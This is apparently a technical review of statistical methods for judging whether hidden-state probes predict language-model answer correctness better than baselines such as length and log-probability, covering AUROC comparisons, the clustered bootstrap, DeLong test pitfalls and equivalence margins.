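A researcher might find that γ is significant and then test separately whether the AUROC improves. Pepe and colleagues prove that, for the true probabilities, these are the same null hypothesis. As before, p(Z) is the probability of a correct answer given the shortcuts, while p(Z, S) also takes the probe score into account. Their argument for AUROC runs as follows:

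1. No ranking based on Z and S can beat a ranking by p(Z, S) at any false-positive rate, so the ROC curve for p(Z) never rises above the one for p(Z, S).
2. If the areas under the two curves are equal, the curves must therefore be identical.
3. Together with the overall rate of correct answers, an ROC curve determines how the predicted probabilities are distributed. Identical curves mean that p(Z) and p(Z, S) have the same distribution, and so the same variance.
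4. Averaging p(Z, S) over all the probe scores that occur with a given Z returns p(Z). It follows that

variance of p(Z, S) − variance of p(Z) = average of (p(Z, S) − p(Z))²

If the left side is zero, the right side is too, and the probe never changes the probability that an answer is correct. If the probe score instead splits every group of answers with a 70% chance of being correct into two halves with chances of 85% and 55%, the variance rises by 0.15² = 0.0225, and the AUROC must also rise.

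The two tests can still give different results on real data because they use different statistics. Pepe and colleagues simulated a moderately useful marker in datasets of 100 cases and 900 controls. A test of the marker's coefficient detected it in 91% of the datasets. A test of the increase in AUROC detected it in 80%, even with a cutoff chosen to give exactly 5% false positives. The widely used DeLong test did far worse because it doesn't account for the models having been fitted.

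They recommend testing the coefficient once and then focusing on the size of the improvement. In their example of 284 patients, adding a blood measurement to a model of kidney artery disease gave a coefficient with a p-value below 0.001 and raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82, with a 95% interval for the increase of 0.01 to 0.08. A doctor could not have judged from the p-value alone whether the improvement justified the measurement.

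### When AUROC, average precision and Brier score disagree

The size of the gain depends on the measure. Average precision is based on a ranking of answers from most to least suspicious. It is the average, across all real errors, of the share of errors among the answers ranked up to and including each one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Like log loss, it is lower for better predictions and depends on the probabilities themselves, not just their order.

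Consider ten answers, two of them wrong. The baseline ranks the errors first and sixth, and the combined model ranks them second and fourth.

| Model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12/16 = 0.75 | (1/1 + 2/6) / 2 = 0.67 |
| Combined | 13/16 = 0.81 | (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50 |

AUROC rises because one error moves up two places while the other moves down only one. Average precision falls because it gives more weight to the top of the list, and the top answer is no longer an error.

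Zhou, Lu and colleagues found a larger conflict in medical data in *Is the new model better?* (2020). They compared two models that predict ovarian failure in 875 survivors of childhood cancer, 50 of whom developed it. One model used the prescribed radiation dose, and the other replaced it with an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. The scaled Brier score in the table is 0 for a model that gives everyone the average risk and 1 for perfect predictions.

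| Model | AUROC | Average precision | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed dose | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Ovarian dose | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The ovarian-dose model predicted a risk of at least 50% for 37 survivors, and 30 of them developed the condition. The other model predicted a risk that high for 13 survivors, and 6 of them developed it. AUROC barely reflects this advantage because it weights improvements equally across the range of risk.

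Zhou and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a new marker to an existing one in 3,200 scenarios where the two markers interact but neither model includes the interaction. AUROC fell in 29 scenarios and average precision in 389. In one scenario with a 1% event rate, AUROC rose by about 0.06 while average precision fell by 0.072. The measures mostly agreed when half the cases were events. When the markers did not interact, every measure improved in every scenario.

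Given this last result, if the probe raises AUROC but lowers average precision by more than chance could explain, the combined model may have the wrong form. For example, the probe might be informative for short answers and misleading for long ones, in which case the model needs a term that multiplies the probe score by length.

Log loss is suited to testing whether the probe adds information, because it estimates the quantity that Hewitt and colleagues define and underlies the likelihood-ratio test. AUROC allows comparison with other papers. Average precision, with errors as the positive class, is more relevant when errors are rare and a system will flag a few answers for review. The researcher should choose the main measure before seeing the results, because the probe may well appear to help on one of the three by chance.

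The net reclassification index is a riskier choice. It measures whether adding a marker moves predicted probabilities in the right direction more often than the wrong one. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015), in *The net reclassification index (NRI)*, give an example in which a badly fitting model gets a positive index from an uninformative marker. They report that measures based on the ROC curve and the Brier score cannot be large just because a model fits poorly.

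### Shuffling scores within levels of the baseline

A permutation test replaces the chi-square distribution with one made from the data. It needs answers to questions outside the probe's training data, ideally one answer per question:

1. Calculate the likelihood-ratio statistic with the real probe scores.
2. Sort the answers into narrow bins by the baseline's predicted probability of a correct answer.
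3. Shuffle the probe scores among the answers in each bin, leaving the labels and shortcuts in place.
4. Refit the combined model and calculate the statistic again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are, say, 999 shuffled results.

If 12 of the 999 shuffled statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.013.

Shuffling probe scores across the whole dataset would break their link with length as well as with the label, but the null hypothesis allows probe score and length to be closely related. Shuffling within bins keeps most of that relationship. Answers in the same bin can still differ in length and slightly in their chance of being correct, so the researcher should check that the result holds with narrower bins.

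Refining the test cannot remove the need for such assumptions. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves this for continuous variables. If a test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% for every possible distribution in which the probe adds nothing, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting a probe that does add something, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a discovery at random 5% of the time.

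Log-probability is continuous, so two answers almost never have exactly the same value. If an answer at −0.1001 is correct and one at −0.1002 is wrong, the probe may have detected a real difference between them. But the true chance of being correct could also jump between those two values, in a pattern too jagged to detect with any finite sample. Ruling this out requires assuming that the chance changes smoothly with log-probability, which is reasonable but can't be proved from the data.

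The generalised covariance measure makes this assumption through two regressions. One predicts the label from the shortcuts, as the composite baseline does, and the other predicts the probe score from the shortcuts. For each answer, the researcher multiplies the two residuals to get R, then calculates

T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If the probe adds nothing and both regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The test can miss a probe whose effects cancel out, such as one that predicts success for short answers and failure for long ones.

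### False gains from a baseline that is too simple

The likelihood-ratio test assumes that the baseline has the right form. Pepe and colleagues warn that a test of the probe's coefficient may be invalid if it doesn't, because the probe can improve the fit by correcting how the baseline models a shortcut, such as output length, even when it adds no information beyond that shortcut.

The earlier example of 50 answers shows how easily this happens. At lengths of 100 and 500 tokens, 6 out of 10 answers were wrong, but at 200, 300 and 400 only 2 out of 10 were. A logistic regression on length cannot fit this U-shaped pattern, so it gives every answer the same 36% chance of being wrong, with a log loss of 0.653. If we add a probe that measures only the square of the length, the combined model can fit the pattern, and its log loss falls to 0.572. The statistic is 2 × 50 × 0.081 = 8.1, with a p-value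 of about 0.004.

The probe contains no information beyond length, yet the test indicates that it does. Collecting more answers would only strengthen this mistaken conclusion; with 500 answers in the same proportions, the statistic would be 81. Evaluating on held-out questions would not expose the mistake either, because the combined model does predict better than this baseline. Adding squared length to the baseline reduces the gain to exactly zero.

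Choosing between simple and flexible baselines before adding the probe guards against this mistake. Pepe and colleagues also ask for calibration, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a predicted probability of 0.7 should be correct. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. The straight-line baseline above is calibrated because it gives every answer a 36% chance of being wrong and 36% of the answers are wrong, but it gives right and wrong answers the same prediction.

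### Shortcuts measured with error

Length and log-probability are known exactly, but difficulty has to be estimated with a proxy, such as a human rating or the number of steps in a solution. These proxies don't fully capture how hard a question is for the model, so a probe can still detect differences in difficulty after controlling for them.

Suppose difficulty correlates at 0.5 with errors, and a probe and a human rating each measure difficulty with some noise and nothing else. The probe correlates at 0.8 with true difficulty and the rating at 0.7. If their noise is independent, the probe correlates at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with errors, the rating at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the two with each other at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The partial correlation between probe and errors, with the rating held fixed, is

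(0.40 − 0.56 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.56²)(1 − 0.35²)) = 0.26

If the rating measured difficulty perfectly, the result would be zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that measurement error can push false-positive rates close to 100% when the proxy is moderately reliable and the sample is large.

Unlike the gain from squared length, this gain is a real improvement in prediction. Anyone who has only the human rating would predict errors better by adding the probe. But the conclusion that the probe detects something other than difficulty is false.

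The same doubt applies to part of the study by Kumaran and colleagues. To control for what the model knew, they sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share that were correct. The probe still added information. But for a question the model gets right half the time, a share based on 20 samples has a standard error of 0.11, so the probe could be measuring the same knowledge more precisely.

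They also report that the weights of the verdict probe and a probe for this knowledge were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.007. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in Gemma's 5,376-dimensional hidden state would typically have a cosine within about 0.014 of zero. Probes with perpendicular weights can also produce correlated scores. For example, if one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second, their weights are perpendicular, but their scores are correlated whenever those two numbers are.

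Stated confidence raises a similar issue because the model had to choose one of ten phrases. A probe that only recovered the same confidence on a finer scale would still improve the prediction. Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a partial readout of a richer internal signal.

More samples per question make a difficulty estimate more reliable. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as Kirin did, holds difficulty fixed, so there is no need to estimate it.

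## Confidence intervals for the gain

A probe can beat the baseline on one set of test questions but not on another. A confidence interval for the gain accounts for this chance variation only if its calculation matches how the researcher collected the answers and trained the models. Most mistakes make the interval too narrow. However, the DeLong test, a popular significance test for AUROCs, is too conservative when researchers apply it to models fitted on the same answers, so it misses real gains.

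### Why the interval must be on the difference

Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.75 and the combined model 0.78 on the same 300 correct and 300 incorrect answers. Separate 95% intervals run from about 0.71 to 0.79 for the baseline and from 0.74 to 0.82 for the combined model. They overlap heavily, but the overlap does not settle whether the gain of 0.03 could be chance. That depends on the correlation r between the two AUROCs, which neither interval contains:

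SE(gain)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. The same two overlapping intervals can lead to opposite conclusions:

| Correlation between the AUROCs | SE of the gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.024 | −0.018 to 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.054 |

*powerROC* (2025) notes that when two models score the same cases, the covariance of their AUROCs is typically positive. The correlation should be especially high here because the combined model uses all the baseline's inputs, so a test set that happens to contain many confident mistakes lowers both AUROCs. Separate confidence intervals for the two AUROCs would establish a gain if they did not overlap, but they usually overlap when the gain is small.

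### The clustered bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates chance variation by drawing new test sets from the existing one. The clustered version draws whole questions. With 150 test questions and four answers to each, it works as follows:

1. Score all 600 answers with the baseline and with the combined model.
2. Draw 150 questions at random with replacement, so that some questions appear several times and others not at all.
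3. Keep all four answers to every question drawn. A question drawn twice contributes two copies of each answer.
4. Calculate both models' AUROCs on this draw and subtract.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and sort the differences. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Both models must be scored on the same draw, or the procedure loses the correlation between their scores. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses the same draws across models for this reason when comparing F1 scores and recall. The same steps work for log loss, average precision or the head-to-head difference.

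Drawing single answers instead of questions would treat the four answers to a question as independent. If the four were identical, the interval would be half as wide as it should be.

Losing the copies in step 3 also makes the interval too narrow. This happened in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, which tested probes on diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly revising partly masked text. Its bootstrap drew programming problems with replacement but merged repeated draws, so each problem counted at most once. One comparison had only 19 problems, and a draw of 19 contains about 12 different ones on average. The study calculated AUROC as an average over problems, and merging makes the interval for such an average about a quarter too narrow. The paper acknowledges the fault and draws no conclusions about significance from these intervals.

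### Fixed models and refitted models

The five steps keep the trained models fixed, so the interval reflects only the choice of test questions. It estimates roughly how much this combined model would beat this baseline on new questions from the same source. That is enough for a team deciding whether to use a probe it has already trained.

A claim about the method, such as that probes on a certain layer add information beyond length and log-probability, must also allow for the choice of training questions, because other training questions would have produced different weights. To include this variation, the researcher resamples the training questions with replacement as well, refits the compression, the probe, the baseline and the combined model, and then evaluates the models on a fresh resample of the test questions.

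If the researcher resamples the whole dataset before splitting it, copies of the same question can land in both the training and test data. Splitting first avoids this. Copies of a question must also stay in the same fold when the researcher calculates out-of-fold probe scores.

A large bootstrap draw contains only about 63% of the original questions, so probes refitted on it learn from less varied data and will often add less. Their gains may then centre below the original estimate, which makes the percentiles misleading. An alternative is to report the original gain plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the refitted gains.

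Percentile intervals fail more seriously when each draw is used both to fit the models and to score them. Wang, Huang and Luedtke (2018), in *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules*, studied tests that diagnose a disease if either of two markers exceeds its threshold. If the thresholds are chosen on the same patients used to score the rule, the two-marker rule can never do worse than one marker, because the second threshold can be set so high that no patient exceeds it. The estimated gain is therefore never negative, even when the second marker is useless, and its distribution peaks at zero with a long right tail. As a result, the lower end of a percentile interval cannot fall below zero.

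Wang, Huang and Luedtke found in simulations that cross-validated gains were approximately normally distributed, whether or not the marker was useful. They therefore repeated the cross-validation in every bootstrap draw and used the standard deviation of the results to build an interval.

### A case with 150 to 546 test groups

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attention features improve a detector that already uses hidden states. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Four Qwen3 models processed a context, a question and an existing answer, and a logistic regression predicted whether the context supported the answer.

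In one comparison, the baseline was a hidden state compressed to 64 numbers, and the researchers added 64 numbers describing which tokens attracted the most attention. The table gives the resulting change in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the threshold for flagging an answer chosen on validation data:

| Model size | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +0.044 | +0.027 | +0.009 |
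| 1.7 billion | −0.030 | +0.012 | +0.002 |
| 4 billion | 0.000 | +0.034 | +0.040 |
| 8 billion | +0.037 | +0.049 | +0.001 |

The test sets contained between 150 and 546 groups of related examples, and Volodichev and colleagues warn that these differences are substantially uncertain. They report significant improvements for only two of the twelve, the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models on HaluBench. The gains of 0.044 on RAGTruth QA and 0.040 on TRIVIA+ were not significant, although they were larger than the significant gain of 0.034, so the size of a gain alone does not reliably show whether it is real.

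The researchers used the Holm correction because each of the twelve comparisons could produce a false positive. The correction sorts the p-values and applies the strictest cutoff to the smallest, which must be below 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. The next must be below 0.05 / 11 = 0.0045, and so on until a p-value misses its cutoff.

The clearest improvements were over a weaker baseline. On RAGTruth QA, nine features of the output probabilities gave an F1 between 0.433 and 0.467, and adding seven attention features raised it by 0.074 to 0.126. All four improvements were significant. But the resulting scores were still lower than those of the hidden states alone, except at the smallest size, where the two were within 0.01. The four results also come from the same dataset, so they are not independent.

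### The DeLong test on models fitted to the same answers

The DeLong test, published in 1988, gives a standard error for the difference between two AUROCs without any resampling. For each correct answer, it uses the share of incorrect answers that score lower, and for each incorrect answer, the share of correct answers that score higher. Subtracting the baseline's share from the combined model's gives one number d per answer. With n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers,

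SE² = (variance of d among correct answers) / n₁ + (variance of d among incorrect answers) / n₀

The test divides the gain by this standard error and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

The DeLong test can be unreliable when a researcher compares the AUROCs of the baseline and the combined model on the same answers used to fit them, even if the baseline has only a few inputs and seems unlikely to overfit. The two models are nested, meaning that the combined model contains all the baseline's inputs. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) criticised this use of the test in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, a medical study that follows their advice, explains that if the added input is useless, the difference in AUROC does not follow a normal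 distribution, and the test has far too few false positives and little power.

Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, measured the effect in simulations. They added a second marker to a weak first one and tested the improvement in three ways. The table shows how often each test was significant at the 5% level:

| Second marker | Cases | Test of its coefficient | DeLong | Permutation test |
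|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 250 | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Useless | 500 | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Useful | 250 | 67% | 13% | 65% |
| Useful | 500 | 91% | 39% | 88% |

They trace the failure to two causes. Logistic regression gives the new marker whichever sign fits the data, so even a useless probe tends to raise the AUROC on those data. The DeLong test assumes that a useless marker lowers the AUROC half the time, but in the simulations this happened only about 20% of the time.

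The test also assumes that the predictions for different cases are independent. But they all use the same fitted weights, so they vary together from one dataset to the next. In one set of simulations, the correlations between predictions ranged from 0.35 to 0.50.

As a result, the test statistic had a mean of 0.353 and a variance of 0.232 instead of 0 and 1. The usual cutoff of 1.96 was more than three of the statistic's actual standard deviations above its mean. Collecting more data does not remove either cause.

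The permutation test in the last column corrects the reference distribution. It splits the new marker into a part that the existing inputs predict linearly and a remainder, shuffles the remainder among the cases, and refits both models. Seshan and colleagues still recommend testing the coefficient, which is simpler and works about as well. The likelihood-ratio test serves the same purpose.

### An interval for small gains

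In *Inference For The Difference In The Area Under The ROC Curve*, Heller, Seshan and colleagues (2017) developed a confidence interval for the gain in AUROC between nested models fitted and compared on the same data. They chose the weights that maximise AUROC instead of fitting them by logistic regression, so adding an input cannot lower the AUROC on that data.

When the added input is useless, the gain multiplied by 2n provably follows a weighted chi-square distribution. Chance gains therefore shrink in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n as under the normal approximation. A test based on this result had roughly the right false positive rate but less power than a test of the coefficient. For a true gain of 0.02 over a baseline AUROC of 0.55, it detected the improvement in 29% of simulations, while the coefficient test detected it in 50%.

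With a useful input, the distribution is eventually normal, but for small gains it is skewed, and larger estimates have larger standard errors. Taking the square root removes most of this dependence. The interval is

√gain ± 1.96 × SE / (2√gain)

with both ends squared afterwards. For a gain of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.006, the ordinary interval runs from −0.002 to 0.022. On the square-root scale, the interval is 0.100 ± 0.059, which becomes 0.002 to 0.025 after squaring.

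A 95% interval should contain the true gain in 95% of datasets. With 500 cases and a baseline AUROC of 0.70, the simulations gave these rates:

| True gain | Ordinary interval | Square-root interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 87.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.005 | 86.0% | 95.5% |
| 0.01 | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| 0.02 | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.8% |

Heller and colleagues applied the method to 206 patients with pancreatic lesions. Adding recent weight loss to three established predictors raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.813, with a confidence interval for the gain of 0.0008 to 0.052. The evidence for an improvement was strong (p = 0.001), but the interval included gains too small to matter.

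The square-root interval never extends below zero, so it cannot show that a probe makes predictions worse. It is also unsuitable for held-out gains, which can be negative.

### When DeLong is acceptable

The DeLong test was designed for scores from models that are already trained. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* reports that the test is valid, whether or not the models are nested, if the researcher trains and fixes both models before testing them on independent data.

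Seshan and colleagues argue that, even on held-out data, a test of equal AUROCs does not test whether a probe adds information. Training gives even a useless probe a small random weight, which adds noise to the baseline and makes the combined model's true AUROC slightly lower than the baseline's. When the baseline marker was informative, the test's false-positive rate on held-out data ranged from 2% to 9% instead of the intended 5%.

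The disagreement is mostly about which claim the test supports. DeLong's test is acceptable for comparing two fixed models on held-out answers, which the fixed-model bootstrap also does. Noise from a useless probe lowers the combined model's AUROC, so it is unlikely to produce a false gain. But a gain near zero does not prove that the probe has no information, because a model trained on more data might use the probe better.

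The standard formula also requires the answers to be independent. If there are several answers per question, the researcher needs the clustered bootstrap or the extension of DeLong's method to clustered data that *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* describes.

### How many answers a small gain needs

A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC before any data exist. For an AUROC of A with n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers,

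SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random correct answers both score higher than a random incorrect one, and Q₂ the chance that one correct answer scores higher than two incorrect ones.

For an AUROC of 0.75 with 300 correct and 300 incorrect answers, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. Then

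SE² = (0.19 + 11.21 + 24.03) / 90,000 = 0.00039

and the standard error is 0.020. If the baseline and the combined model both have this standard error and their AUROCs correlate at 0.8, the standard error of the gain is

0.0198 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.0125

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.025, on each side of the observed gain. A gain of 0.02 would therefore not be distinguishable from zero.

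This assumes one answer per question. If the 600 answers instead come from 150 questions with four answers each, a rough adjustment uses the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar answers to the same question are. With m answers per question and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The 600 answers are equivalent to about 240 independent ones, and the half-width grows from 0.025 to 0.039. Even unlimited answers to the same 150 questions would be equivalent to only 300 independent ones, so adding new questions is more useful.

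The factor is exact for simple averages but approximate for AUROC. The relevant similarity is that of the differences d in the DeLong formula, which may be weaker than that of the labels. A pilot dataset and the clustered bootstrap give a better estimate.

Halving the interval takes four times as many answers, so small gains are expensive to establish:

| Goal for a gain of 0.01 | One answer per question | Four answers per question |
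|---|---|---|
| Half-width of 0.01 | 3,600 answers | 9,100 answers, 2,300 questions |
| 80% chance of excluding zero | 7,400 answers | 18,500 answers, 4,600 questions |

If the true gain is 0.01 and the interval's half-width is also 0.01, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time, so the second row requires twice as many answers.

These numbers depend strongly on the correlation between the two AUROCs. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.8, a half-width of 0.01 would take about 900 independent answers instead of 3,600. A combined model that barely changes the baseline's ranking may well have a correlation that high, so the correlation is worth estimating from pilot data.

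The balance of labels also affects the standard error. With 540 correct and 60 incorrect answers, still 600 in total, the standard error of a single AUROC rises from 0.020 to 0.028. Kirin's interval on the new grade-school problems is wide partly because there were few errors.

### Dependence between cross-validation folds

Five-fold cross-validation produces five gains. Suppose they are 0.06, 0.00, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03, with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation s of 0.022. If we treat them as independent, the standard error is s / √5 = 0.010. The larger multiplier needed for five values then gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.058.

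But the five gains are not independent, because any two of the training sets share three of their four folds. A common adjustment, called the corrected resampled t-test, adds the ratio of test to training answers:

SE² = (1/5 + 1/4) × s²

The standard error rises to 0.015, and the interval becomes −0.012 to 0.072. The adjustment was derived for repeated random splits, so it is only approximate for folds that never overlap.

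Resampling the out-of-fold scores as if they came from one fixed model misses some variation because it ignores the links that shared training answers create between folds. It also averages over five slightly different models instead of measuring one finished probe. Nested cross-validation estimates the missing variation by running a full cross-validation inside each training set and comparing its result with the result on the held-out fold. For linear probes, the extra computation is usually practical once the hidden states have been saved.

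Repeating the cross-validation with new folds, as Kirin did on the logic puzzles, and averaging the gains makes the estimate less dependent on any single split. But all the repeats use the same questions, so treating each one as a new dataset would make the standard error too small.

### Variation between training seeds

A seed sets the random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so a linear probe trained this way to convergence hardly depends on the seed. A neural-network probe can give a different gain with each seed.

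Suppose the standard error from the choice of test questions is 0.0125 and the gain has a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. For a claim about the training method based on one run, the two sources combine to

√(0.0125² + 0.010²) = 0.016

Averaging the gain over ten seeds reduces this to 0.0129. More seeds cannot reduce it below 0.0125, because every run uses the same test questions. An error bar computed only from the spread between seeds would be 0.010 / √10 = 0.003, which leaves out most of the uncertainty.

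If the claim is about one finished probe, variation between seeds does not matter, as long as the researcher did not choose the seed by its test result.

### Choosing the layer on the test data

When a probe's layer is chosen for having the highest measured gain, that gain is usually higher than the true one. Suppose a probe adds nothing at any layer, the standard error of each gain is 0.0125, and the layers are similar enough to behave like five independent attempts. The best layer would then show a gain of about 0.015 on average. An ordinary bootstrap that keeps this layer fixed would put an interval around the inflated gain without correcting it.

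*A Heckler in the Hidden State* acknowledges this limit on its own results. On DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model, the probe's best layer had an AUROC of 0.842 on 95 attempts at 19 problems, compared with 0.838 for the entropy of the output tokens. That 0.004 difference could easily come from the choice of layer. The best layer also changed in five of the six diffusion models when the researchers reconstructed the curves across layers.

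Volodichev and colleagues used one middle layer for the hidden states, so they didn't need to search for a layer. If a researcher does search within the training questions, an interval computed by refitting the models must include a new search in every draw, because a different layer might have scored best on a different set of training questions. If the researcher has compared all the layers on the test set, the gain measured there for the best layer is biased, and the remedy is to fix that layer and test it on new questions.

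## What a tie between the probe and the baseline shows

A probe ties with the composite baseline when the interval for the head-to-head difference includes zero. A tie can occur because the probe only measures length and confidence, because it has information the baseline lacks, or because the test set is too small to show which predicts better. To tell these apart, the researcher needs the gain from adding the probe to the baseline, with its interval.

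### How two equal scores can combine into a better one

Suppose the baseline's log-odds and the probe's log-odds each follow a normal distribution among correct answers and another, with the same spread, among incorrect ones. The separation d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If we subtract a random incorrect answer's score from a random correct answer's score, the result is normal with mean d and variance 2. The chance that it is positive is

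AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a separation of 0.954.

Let the baseline have separation d₁ and the probe d₂, and let r be the correlation between the two scores among answers with the same label. Adding the scores with weights a and b gives a separation of

(a·d₁ + b·d₂) / √(a² + b² + 2abr)

This is largest when a is proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ and b to d₂ − r·d₁. The squared separation of the best combination is then

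D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

If the probe and the baseline both have an AUROC of 0.75, the result depends entirely on r:

| Correlation within each class | AUROC of the combination | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.782 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.756 | 0.006 |

The head-to-head difference is zero in every row, so it gives no information about the gain. At a correlation of 0.9, the two scores are nearly identical, and distinguishing the gain from zero would take thousands of answers.

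Rearranging the formula isolates the probe's contribution:

D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when d₂ equals r·d₁. With a baseline AUROC of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5, this has an odd consequence:

| Probe AUROC | AUROC of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.782 |
| 0.63 | 0.750 |
| 0.75 | 0.782 |
| 0.80 | 0.814 |

A probe at chance adds as much to the baseline as a probe that ties with it, while a probe at 0.63 adds nothing. The probe at 0.63 predicts correctness exactly as well as its overlap with the baseline implies. The probe at chance helps by removing noise from the baseline. For example, rare names might lower an answer's log-probability whether or not the answer is correct. A probe that detects only how common the names are cannot predict correctness on its own, but the combined model can give it a negative weight to correct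 the log-probability for this effect.

A probe that beats the baseline must add information to it, because a model combining the two could give the shortcuts no weight. The gain from the best combination is therefore at least as large as the probe's lead over the baseline. A probe can also add information without beating the baseline, as the probes at 0.50 and 0.75 do.

These formulas require roughly normal scores with the same spread and correlation in both classes. If the scores meet those conditions, the researcher can measure r separately among correct and incorrect answers and calculate the AUROC the combined model should achieve. If the model's held-out AUROC is much lower, the model may be poorly fitted.

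### Showing that any gain is too small to matter

An interval that includes zero does not show that the probe adds nothing, because the interval may also include large gains. To claim that the probe adds nothing worthwhile, the researcher needs to set a margin (the smallest gain that would matter) and have evidence that the probe's gain is below it.

The margin should depend on the intended use. Suppose a system flags suspicious answers for review and may wrongly flag 10% of the correct ones. If scores are normally distributed, the system catches 37% of errors at a baseline AUROC of 0.75, and would catch 41% at 0.77 and 46% at 0.80. A team that would install a probe only if it caught at least nine more errors in every hundred could set the margin at 0.05. The researcher must set the margin before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards can make almost any gain look negligible or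 important.

The standard method is the two one-sided tests procedure. Donald Schuirmann described it in 1987 for comparing drug formulations, and Daniël Lakens later popularised it in psychology. For a margin m, it tests two hypotheses separately, each at the 5% level:

1. The true difference is −m or lower.
2. The true difference is m or higher.

If the researcher can reject both null hypotheses, they can conclude that the difference lies between −m and m. This happens exactly when the 90% interval falls entirely inside that range. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one tail of 5%. Running two tests requires no correction because both must succeed.

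The claim that a probe adds no more than m depends only on the second test, which requires the upper end of the 90% interval to be below m. The claim that a probe could replace the baseline requires the lower end of the head-to-head interval to be above −m.

With 600 independent answers and the standard error of 0.0125 calculated earlier, a measured gain of 0.004 has a 90% interval from −0.017 to 0.025. The gain is not significant, but the interval includes values above the margin of 0.02, so the result is unresolved. With 2,400 answers and the same measured gain, the interval would run from −0.006 to 0.014, and the researcher could conclude that the probe adds less than 0.02.

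### What each result allows a researcher to claim

The table combines the head-to-head difference with the gain. It uses the 95% interval throughout, which makes it slightly harder to show that there is no worthwhile gain than a 90% interval would.

| Head-to-head difference | Gain is above zero | Gain may be zero but is below the margin | Gain may be zero or above the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe ahead | The probe predicts better and adds information | Any gain is too small to matter, or the combined model fits badly | The probe predicts better, so it should add something, but the size is unknown |
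| Tie | The probe and the baseline have different information, and using both is better | This probe adds nothing worthwhile to this baseline | No claim about added information |
| Probe behind | The probe is weaker but supplies something the baseline lacks | The baseline predicts better, and this probe adds nothing worthwhile | The baseline predicts better, but the probe may still add something |

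A gain can be above zero but below the margin, so the researcher should also report where the interval for the gain lies relative to the margin. If the whole interval is below zero, adding the probe made predictions worse, usually because the combined model overfitted.

All these claims apply only to the probe and the baseline that the researcher tested.

### A lead smaller than the margin

The correctness probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested are in the top left of the table. They had required a head-to-head lead of 0.05, and both probes fell short. The test data included nearly 120,000 reasoning traces for each model, so the intervals are narrow:

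| | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Text baseline, AUROC | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Head-to-head difference [95% interval] | 0.035 [0.032, 0.039] | 0.036 [0.032, 0.040] |
| Gain [95% interval] | 0.037 [0.034, 0.040] | 0.041 [0.037, 0.045] |

Both differences are clearly above zero, so this is not a tie. If we also apply the 0.05 margin to the gain, the intervals show that the gain is smaller than the margin. The probes add information to the text features, but less than the researchers had decided would count.

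Adding the eleven text features to the probe raises AUROC by only about 0.002 for the smaller model and 0.004 for the larger one. This suggests that the probe already captures most of what those features measure. The text baseline did not include token log-probabilities, so the result does not show how much the probe would add to those.

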